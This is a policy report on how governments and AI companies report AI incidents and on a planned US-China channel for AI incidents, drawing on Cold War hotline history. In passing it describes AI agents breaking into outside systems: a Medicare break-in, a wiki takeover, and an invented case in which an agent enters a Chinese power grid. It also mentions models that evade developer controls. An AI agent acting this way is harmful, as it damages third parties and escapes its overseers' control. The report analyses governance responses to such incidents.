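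OpenAI said the wiki episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the episode was really different from the Hugging Face break-in, which had security consequences for somebody else, while the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But a government would care that an American agent had taken over a website in another country, whatever the company called it. Better monitoring would not have helped, because OpenAI already had the facts but classified them in a way that did not lead it to tell anyone outside the company.

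### What companies have to report

OpenAI and Anthropic conceded in Sydney that they currently choose whether to report a case like the Medicare break-in, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Both said they would welcome being required to report such cases.

In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, OpenAI committed to investigating and disclosing such cases, which any employee can flag. The company aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify a third party. A break-in at a foreign power company would probably count as complex, so OpenAI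 would have no deadline for disclosing the kind of incident that matters most to other governments.

These are also deadlines for telling the public. If OpenAI published first, Beijing could learn about an American agent in its grid from the newspapers. Australian officials had a similar but milder worry. Two days after OpenAI announced the framework, a member of the minister's staff asked whether the Medicare break-in fell under it. The security chief at Services Australia then planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

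California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI go further than a company's own promise. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had already signed the European code when it said that nobody had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet both sets of rules, shows how a company might interpret them.

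The framework mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It helpfully does not distinguish between harm at home and harm abroad. But the Medicare agent injured nobody, and the agent at the Chinese power company did not cut off anyone's electricity. The danger in the Chinese case was what Beijing might conclude, which a count of deaths and dollars does not measure. The framework also lists loss of control as a risk, including a model that evades its developer's controls, or one that does something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A quiet break-in might fit one of these descriptions, but a company could argue that it does not.

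Unreleased models are a larger gap. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal ones only "in some cases", when the risk comes from their getting around oversight. The Medicare model was internal, and so was the agent in the invented case. Companies try out new abilities on such models first, sometimes with weaker safeguards, so many accidents are likely to start there. (OpenAI's own incident response plan has a broader scope than the laws, so its staff may well investigate an incident that they have no duty to report.)

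A report also has to reach the federal government, which conducts foreign policy. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are state laws, so state officials would have to recognise that a company's report concerned another country and pass it to Washington. Under the European rules, EU officials might learn about an American agent before the White House did. OpenAI said in September that it was still working on proposals for reporting safety and security incidents to the federal government.

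China's 2025 national emergency response plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Xi has also called repeatedly for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and has mentioned "technological loss of control" as a concern. Both suggest that Beijing takes the problem seriously. But officials can carry out an emergency plan only once they know there is an emergency, and a Chinese agent that breaks into an American utility may cause no emergency in China. China's measures for reporting cybersecurity incidents could have the same weakness if a company has to report only what happens to its own network, because the network of the laboratory the agent came from would be working normally.

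Australia is approaching the problem from the victim's side. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. They include a mandatory deadline for reporting breaches and other harms caused by AI, though its length was still unclear. A new regulator would be able to impose large penalties, and the government intends to introduce a bill in 2027. National standards due by the end of 2026 would also set out how companies must notify the government, so reports should no longer be sent to a general inbox.

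Such a law bypasses the developer's own government. That could work for Australia, where OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre and has a lot to lose. An American laboratory without business in China would have much less reason to obey a similar Chinese law, and might have good reasons not to send Chinese officials details of its unreleased models. Between rivals, the notice will probably have to go through the two governments.

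Penalties also discourage companies from reporting incidents. After OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in, Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. The agent turned out not to have broken any current law, but the next company to find something awkward in its logs will remember the threat. Australia plans to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time. This seems sensible, particularly for incidents that the victim might never notice. The protection has to be generous enough that a company's lawyers recommend reporting even while the facts are unclear.

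### Whether domestic reporting has to come first

Specialists disagree on how much of this must be in place before Washington and Beijing can usefully exchange notices. Paul Triolo, who advises on China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thinks they would need technical staff to do this, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutes.

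Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, want the two governments to start on the channel now. They agree that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, and that a government with limited knowledge of what its own companies are doing could cause confusion or misperception. But they fear that waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long, because a channel takes time to set up and AI's risks are growing quickly. A voluntary channel is also cheap.

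The Medicare case supports Triolo's view of what a channel needs in order to work. If the break-in had happened in China, a perfect link between Washington and Beijing in June would not by itself have brought the notice forward. American officials would have had nothing to send for the first 55 days, and for the next 29 they would have depended on OpenAI choosing to tell them.

The link doesn't have to wait, though. Karson and Koh are talking about when to begin, and the two governments could build both things at once without contradicting Triolo's argument. A link could also be useful before companies have any duty to report, because the victim can use it to ask about an intrusion. If Beijing sent Washington the addresses and times, American officials could ask the main laboratories whether any of their agents had been active there. OpenAI's framework already lists word from a regulator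 as one way the company may discover an incident. Searching for one known intrusion should be far quicker than going through billions of old test runs, and might take hours. But officials would still need to reach someone at the laboratory on that Friday night in California.

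## How Washington and Moscow kept crisis links working

Once American officials know that an American AI agent is inside a Chinese power company, they need a way to tell Beijing. Washington and Moscow have more experience with this problem than any other pair of rivals. They set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, a reporting system between their navies in 1972, permanently staffed notification offices in 1987 and several cyber links in 2013. Some still work despite the war in Ukraine, but others stopped when relations worsened.

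### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow came close to nuclear war with no quick way to write to each other. One Soviet message took so long to reach President Kennedy that a second arrived in the meantime, according to Barbara Maranzani of History.com. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger. Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that his staff could only pray that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

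The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, each government had to keep its own end running continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The promise about delivery mattered as much as the cable, because a message could arrive and still not reach the leader in time.

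The hotline used teletype machines, which print at one end what an operator types at the other, and was never a red telephone. The planners chose text because they feared that leaders would misunderstand each other's speech, particularly through an interpreter during a crisis. With text, each leader could write in his own language, and the recipient's translators could work from his exact words. A press caption from August 1963, reproduced by Crypto Museum, describes the use of both languages as a protection against translation errors. A written message also gives the recipient time to consult advisers before replying.

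The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as the back-up. For secrecy, the machines scrambled each message with random characters from a punched paper tape, which the operators used only once. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) notes that both ends used the same Norwegian-made equipment, so neither government had to show the other its own secret ciphers. (Maranzani calls Norway a neutral country, but it was a founding member of NATO.)

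Operators tested the line every hour. According to Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*, the Americans typically sent passages from Shakespeare or an encyclopedia, and the Soviets sent pages from a Russian dictionary or articles from *Pravda*. Whatever the text, each test that arrived confirmed that the machines worked and that somebody was awake at the other end.

The leaders first used the hotline in earnest in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. American and Soviet warships were both in the Mediterranean, and each government worried about what the other's forces were doing. On 8 June, after Israeli forces had attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier over the hotline that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Washington would want to send Beijing a similar message about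 a runaway agent, explaining that the alarming activity Beijing could see was not aimed at China. But Johnson had sent the aircraft and knew what they were doing, whereas Washington might not know what a runaway agent was doing.

Leaders used the line again over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to Ruhl. The Soviet army still stayed there for nine years. A hotline can correct a mistaken belief about what a government is doing, but it is much less useful when the other side already understands the government's actions.

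The two governments kept adding to the system. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents, using the hotline in urgent cases. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines so that they could send maps, charts and drawings, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) records. Officials reporting an AI incident would also need to send written data, since a list of internet addresses and login times is almost useless when read out over the phone.

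### Rules and yearly meetings for the two navies

A link between leaders could do little to stop captains and pilots from frightening each other at sea. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships shadowed each other at close range and sometimes collided, and aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. In late 1970, the Soviet government accepted an American proposal for talks. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

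The agreement banned the behaviour that a nervous captain could most easily take for the start of an attack, but it did not limit how many ships either side could build or where on the high seas they could sail. Ships had to stay well clear of each other, and a ship watching another had to keep far enough away not to endanger it. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. Each navy also had to warn mariners, normally three to five days ahead, about activities that would endanger shipping.

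The two navies dealt with each other directly over incidents. The US Navy reported them to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy reported them to the US naval attaché in Moscow. Delegations of officers met once a year to review them.

The IncSea agreement faced a hard test in 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). US Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was where the Americans could seek redress for such violations.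 He also warned that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new agreement.

The American delegation went to Moscow but turned down the lavish social programme. This annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan. The next three reviews were modest but cordial. In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when the Americans had raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

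Winkler's history of the agreement found that the number and severity of incidents fell dramatically after 1972, according to a review from Air University. The decline is hard to quantify. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, counts more than 300 reportable incidents in Winkler's list since 1972, but these include encounters with the Chinese navy as well as the Soviet and Russian ones. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the agreement, since Nixon and Brezhnev were improving relations generally in the same years. Lehman's examples are more persuasive evidence of the agreement's effect than the totals, because in each of them one navy complained about a particular practice and the other changed it.

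The agreement covered only the high seas, and it worked less well where the two sides disagreed about which rules applied. In 1988, two American warships asserted a right of passage through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, and Soviet ships rammed both.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983, a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed a pair of offices that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The senators also wanted the offices to help manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. On 15 September 1987, the two governments agreed on a much narrower role. As Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) explain in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the offices became a secure channel for the notices that arms control agreements required. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is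 in the Ministry of Defence.

The American centre began operating on 1 April 1988. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) describes a handful of officers on duty in a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department. The centre has two back-up sites, and its lines to Russia run through both satellites and undersea cables. The American and Russian staffs exchange test messages every two hours.

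Most of the messages are tedious, and the officers handle them quickly because the format seldom changes. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, every notice began with a code for the country, the year, the notice's number in that year's sequence and the number of its format, according to the Defense Department. If the sequence jumps from 412 to 414, the recipient knows a message is missing. Each format had agreed wording in a fixed order, so drafters mostly filled in blanks. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* notes that this also helps the translators, and that a computer can translate some notices.

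The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. From 2017 to 2022, according to figures that the American centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the two countries exchanged 12,892 notices under New START alone, or about six a day. The same figures show only 26 cyber notices, including those the American centre exchanged with European countries. The staff therefore had a lot of practice passing messages to each other, but very little of it involved the kind of incident this report covers.

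The centre's best-known message concerned a military alert rather than a treaty. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, and officials worried about how Moscow would interpret this. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual link between the two militaries, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the centre saying that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day, though nobody has shown that he called because of the message.

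Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russian crews in 1995. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but for reasons still unknown, the news never reached the officers watching the radars. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian risk reduction centre would have got the notice to the right people. This is plausible, because the centre is inside the defence ministry, but the notice could still have been lost between the centre and the radar crews. The Norwegian case resembles OpenAI's e-mail to the Australian agency in September 2026, because in both cases a government was sent true and important information that did not reach the people who needed it.

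### The cyber links of 2013 and the warning of 2016

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three links for cyber incidents, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The first connected the two countries' computer emergency response teams, which deal with attacks on national networks, to exchange technical information. The second authorised the risk reduction centres to carry cyber messages, and the third was a direct line between senior White House and Kremlin officials for dangerous situations.

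The agreement thus set up separate links for engineers, duty officers and political advisers. An engineer can explain what a piece of malicious code does but can't make promises for a president. A presidential adviser can, though they may not understand the code.

A working group was supposed to meet twice a year to discuss cyber threats, but it met only once, in November 2013, according to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), a Russian account from PIR Center. The Obama administration then froze the group's parent commission because of the conflict over Ukraine.

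The best-documented use of the links came three years later. After American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was interfering in the 2016 presidential election, Obama raised the matter with Putin in person that September. On 7 October, his national security adviser, Susan Rice, handed the Russian ambassador a written warning. Rice described the reply, which came about a week later, as "denial and obfuscation".

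On 31 October, eight days before the vote, Washington sent another warning through the risk reduction centres. It used a template designed for crises, according to a newspaper column that VOA cites. Some reporters called the link the red phone, but the message seems to have gone by e-mail, as *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) points out. The message mentioned the scanning of state election systems. According to NBC Philadelphia, Washington also used it to tell Moscow that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace.

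Rice did not regard using this link as an escalation. Russian officials had often objected that Washington was not raising its complaints through official channels, and she wanted to take that argument away. The Senate committee knew of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, of which only three were substantive. The Americans sent further technical information about the intrusions. Moscow denied any connection with the intrusions and said it had also been a victim of some of the same activity.

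The exchange succeeded as communication, since the message got through, Moscow answered, and both governments had a written record. Any effect on what Russia did is much harder to find. Putin had already heard the complaint in person and received a letter about it, so the electronic message added mainly technical detail. Even if Russian hackers held back on election day, nobody outside the Kremlin can say whether this message was the reason.

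In 2016, Washington used the link to ask Moscow about an intrusion, and Moscow replied that it had nothing to do with it. That denial is the most troubling part of the exchange for anyone planning a link for AI incidents. If a runaway AI agent broke into China's power grid, Washington's honest denial would read much the same to Beijing.

The technical link later showed more promise for a time. After Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva in June 2021, the emergency response teams resumed contact and exchanged information about attacks on one country that seemed to come from the other. In January 2022, Russian police arrested several members of the criminal hacking group REvil, and Russia's security service said that it had acted on an American request. But this cooperation was against criminals whom both governments could disown. They could also disown a runaway agent, provided the victim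 believed that it really was a runaway.

### The UN's contact directory

Most governments have nothing like these bilateral links, and some would not know whom to call if an intrusion came from abroad. In May 2024, the United Nations launched a global directory of contacts for cyber incidents, in which each country can name a diplomat and a technical specialist. By then, 92 countries had nominated people, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024).

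The organisers check the directory with "ping" tests, in which they message the contacts and time their replies, though a quick reply shows only that somebody reads the inbox. The tests matter because officials change jobs and entries go out of date, a problem that UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, raised before the launch.

Governments debated this in July 2026, and the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* records some scepticism. Argentina's delegate said the directory would need more than ping tests to succeed, because governments also had to trust it enough to use it in an incident. Vanuatu's delegate said the same few officials in a small state may have to answer requests through the UN directory, a cybercrime network and several regional arrangements. The delegate wanted certainty about what happens when somebody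 uses a channel, rather than more channels. Tonga's delegate said relationships formed before an attack on the country's health system had brought quick help from its partners.

The European Union sees the directory mainly as a tool for states with no existing contact, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement*. That seems right here too. If an American agent got into a hospital's systems in a country that rarely deals with Washington on cyber matters, the directory could save a day of searching for the right person. The United States and China need a faster channel, staffed by people who expect such calls.

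### What has survived since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the brief cyber cooperation. The Americans suspended the consultations, and the PIR Center expects little meaningful cooperation until the war is over. Putin had proposed in 2020 that the two countries write a cyber version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but there is no public sign that their officials seriously considered it. It is less clear whether the original agreement's yearly reviews have continued. The U.S. Navy publicised one in Moscow in July 2018, but Winkler expected no celebrations for the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in 2022.

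The risk reduction centres held up much better. After Russia suspended New START in February 2023, American officials kept sending notices voluntarily until June, hoping Russia would resume its own. In December 2023, Hammer reported that notices from Russia would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. Yet both staffs kept sending test messages every two hours, and both governments still announced their ballistic missile launches.

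New START expired in February 2026. As of July, Russian officials still said they were committed to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The 1963 hotline, now much modernised, still operates. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would make the American centre permanent by law and require a linguist who can translate Chinese and Russian to be on duty there at all times, according to Congress Docket's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*.

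The cyber consultations may have been easier to stop partly because they were meetings between senior officials, which are a visible sign of normal relations. A government that wants to show its anger cancels such meetings first. Neither government gains much politically by telling a few duty officers to stop sending test messages. The navies' reviews of the early 1980s fit this explanation fairly well, since the Americans kept the meetings and cut the banquets. But these are only a few cases, and both governments may simply value nuclear links more than cyber ones.

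### Whether hotlines prevent wars

Nobody can properly test the common claim that hotlines kept the Cold War from becoming a shooting war. Ruhl points out that most crisis messages are classified and that we can't rerun history without the hotline. The cases that governments make public may also be the flattering ones, since officials have more reason to publicise a message that reflects well on them than one that nobody read in time. The American centre, for example, framed the message of 11 September and hung it on the wall.

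People also credit the hotline with preventing wars that other things may have prevented. Both governments feared nuclear war before and after the hotline opened in 1963. When American screens showed Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980, officers checked their own sensors and found the alarms were false, without needing confirmation from Moscow.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who favour the centres, concede that thousands of notices don't by themselves show that the risk of war has fallen, and that there is little public evidence that the centres reduced it. They propose a more modest measure, such as how quickly staff translate a message and pass it to the agencies that need it. A link that passes messages quickly can still fail to prevent a war, because the outcome depends on who reads the message and how they react.

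There is better evidence for the weaker claim that a working link lets a government correct a particular misunderstanding when it wants to and the other side is willing to listen. The messages about the *Liberty* and the alert of 2001 are examples. Links also cost little compared with what they might prevent, so governments can justify having one without proof that they stop wars.

### What a link for AI incidents could borrow

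The strongest lesson is that crisis links depend on the people at each end. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, somebody must pick up the message and quickly pass it to the responsible agencies. For an AI incident, those would include the agencies that can reach the laboratories and those that defend the power grid, as well as the foreign ministry. A duty officer who could reach only the foreign ministry would risk repeating the Norwegian mistake.

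Officials should also agree on the forms before they need them. The treaty notices are in effect authorised in advance, so staff can send one without asking a minister. Pre-agreed forms would help greatly on the Friday night in California, when every draft would otherwise go to lawyers and political advisers. The centres can also send free-form messages, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a crisis format that the receiving system would flag as urgent. A link for AI incidents would need free-form messages too, because a runaway agent may do something the forms don't cover.

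A crisis link for AI incidents should have at least two independent routes, as both the hotline and the centres do. Players in RAND's exercise pointed out that this is even more important if the incident may affect communications. The specialists on each side should also meet regularly to review past cases, even when relations are bad. The navies' experience is the best evidence for this, though captains had shared habits and a common law of the sea that AI engineers and intelligence officers lack.

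The routine traffic is the hardest part to copy. The centres exchanged several notices a day because missiles and bombers moved constantly, whereas serious AI incidents are rare enough that a dedicated link might sit idle for months. Test messages and joint exercises would keep the equipment working and the staff alert, but they would not give officials practice in admitting an awkward fact to a rival. Washington and Beijing could get some of that practice by setting the notification threshold low enough that they also report minor incidents, such as an agent that tried and failed to log in to a foreign website.

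## Setting up an AI incident link between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a phone line between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008. Beijing has several times refused to take calls just when American officials most wanted to explain themselves, whereas Moscow usually answered Washington's crisis messages, even if only with a denial. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a separate link for AI incidents, but the agreement contains only one sentence about it.

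### The lines that already exist

Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on a leaders' hotline in October 1997, and it opened the following spring. It carries speech, whereas the line between Washington and Moscow carries text, so both presidents have to be free at the same time and depend on interpreters. In practice, American and Chinese leaders usually talk by phone only after their staffs have arranged the call.

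The Defense Telephone Link connects the Pentagon with China's defence ministry. The two sides agreed to set it up in February 2008, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April. Either side reportedly has to request a call 48 hours ahead. During the invented weekend at the power company, officials in Beijing had a report on the intruder by 1 a.m. on Saturday, California time. Under the 48-hour rule, if they had requested a call immediately, it would have taken place at 1 a.m. on Monday, after the agent had spent more than two days in the control network.

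The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, also from 1998, set up regular meetings between officers about safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the agreement Washington and Moscow signed in 1972, it has no list of banned manoeuvres, and the US and Chinese militaries agreed on rules of behaviour only in 2014. The meetings still take place. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how both sides had applied the rules that year.

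Barack Obama and Xi Jinping came closer to an AI incident link in September 2015. They agreed that each government would respond to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity from its territory, and that officials could use a hotline if a request stalled. Beijing could have used such a hotline to ask about the intruder at the power company. But the 2015 hotline was part of a cybercrime dialogue that lapsed during Trump's first term, and there is little public evidence that anybody used it in an emergency.

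### Calls that Beijing did not take

The leaders' hotline was about a year old when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said that their planners had used a faulty map and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, an explanation Beijing never accepted. Clinton tried to phone Jiang to explain the accident, but Jiang did not speak to him for a week.

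On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane, with 24 crew aboard, made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent about half a day trying to reach somebody senior before a Chinese diplomat would see him. China held the crew for 11 days.

Beijing also cancelled talks between senior commanders, the two defence ministries' policy talks and the maritime safety meetings after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, while these contacts were suspended, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. The suspended contacts resumed only after Joe Biden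 and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

American officials tend to see such silence as a tactic that Beijing uses to show anger or to get something in return for resuming contact. Some also suspect that no Chinese officer dares to speak to an American until the Communist Party's leaders have agreed on what to say. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that Washington's hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

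Chinese officials have blamed their refusals to talk on Washington's recent actions. After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had attacked a civilian airship. In May 2023, Beijing turned down a Pentagon proposal for Austin to meet Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, in Singapore in early June, citing American sanctions on Li. In Beijing's eyes, a minister who agreed to talk would have been treating relations as normal while the Americans offered no redress.

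Both accounts could be partly right, and they suggest different remedies. If slow collective decision-making causes the silence, a written message helps because Chinese officials can study it while their leaders decide. If the silence is a protest, better equipment will not end it, although officials may read a message that they refuse to answer.

In 1999, 2001 and 2023, Beijing considered itself the injured party. An American AI agent in a Chinese power grid would put it in that position again, so Chinese leaders might refuse to talk just when Washington had an innocent explanation to offer.

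Beijing did take two important calls from General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. Milley phoned his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October to say that none was coming. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol. The two generals already knew each other, and nobody in China had been hurt. Nobody outside Beijing can say how much the calls changed Chinese leaders' minds.

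When Milley's calls became public in September 2021, Trump said that they might amount to treason. Milley told the Senate that his job included conveying the president's intentions, and that senior Pentagon officials had known of the calls. An American official who tells Beijing about an AI accident could face similar accusations, particularly if the notice embarrasses an American company. Officials would be safer from such accusations, and could probably act more quickly, if the president had authorised these notices in writing beforehand.

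### How AI got onto the agenda

Biden and Xi first discussed a possible emergency channel for AI at Woodside. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk" (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about the idea. A large American delegation therefore arrived in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended recalled that the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned the conversation to American restrictions on technology exports.

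Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". That November in Peru, Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found it uninterested.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company held back its general release. This alarmed both governments, and officials began quietly discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior administration official compared it to existing channels with China on other sensitive subjects, but admitted that nobody had decided what it would look like or how formal it would be.

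In an interview during the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that he added they could have a "wholesome" discussion because the United States was "in the lead". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly argues in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. But if the United States will talk only while it is ahead, the arrangement could be at risk once Chinese models catch up. Bessent's remark also gave Chinese officials another reason to suspect that the talks were meant to keep them behind.

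Bessent focused on the link in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi visited Washington in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 24 September, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of their trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

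(The Commerce Ministry was presumably counting only dialogues within the trade talks, since American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva.)

### What the two governments agreed

Xi's visit ended on Friday 25 September. The White House released its fact sheet late that night, and the Chinese government published its statement on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant sentences from both, which are similar enough to compare phrase by phrase.

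| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | "established" | "agree[d] on the establishment" |
| Purpose of the talks | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
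| The link | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. Beijing did not confirm this. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "AI" itself. This matters little as long as Washington means the same thing by both terms. But a lawyer could later argue that an "SI incident" must involve an exceptionally powerful model, which would exclude an ordinary agent that gets into a power grid through an unchanged factory password. The two governments could prevent that argument by naming the systems they mean.

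The White House wrote that the dialogue already existed, whereas the Chinese government wrote that the two countries had agreed to establish it. Both governments wrote only that they had agreed to establish the link, so neither claimed on the day of the announcement that it was working.

The wording is so similar that negotiators had probably agreed on it and disagreed only about the name. But the text leaves out most of what an official would need during an incident. It does not name an office on either side, set a deadline, or require either government to notify the other of anything. Berkowitz and Stan both pointed out that the announcement left unclear which incidents would count.

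In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche says a hotline could be "a step in the right direction". Officials would need one to begin explaining an intrusion, though it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

At the summit, the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They announced this separately from the AI link and did not explain how the two would fit together.

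### From the announcement to early December

The militaries acted first. Their working group on crisis communication and prevention held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson quoted by Global Times said the officers had discussed how to strengthen communication and avoid miscalculation. He did not mention AI in his published remarks.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the link on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quotes the official text in Russian translation. Bessent said that the two countries were creating a direct line on which each could promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. He described the line as work in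 progress, more than six weeks after the summit.

His description also suggests that each government would mainly report on its own country's models. Nothing in the speech rules out questions from the country that was hit, but the two governments should agree in writing that it can use the line to ask them, as Beijing would have needed to do in the invented weekend.

Bessent also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

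Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported soon afterwards that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI and that Washington had not yet published its own. Bessent later described an understanding about human control of military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement includes it.

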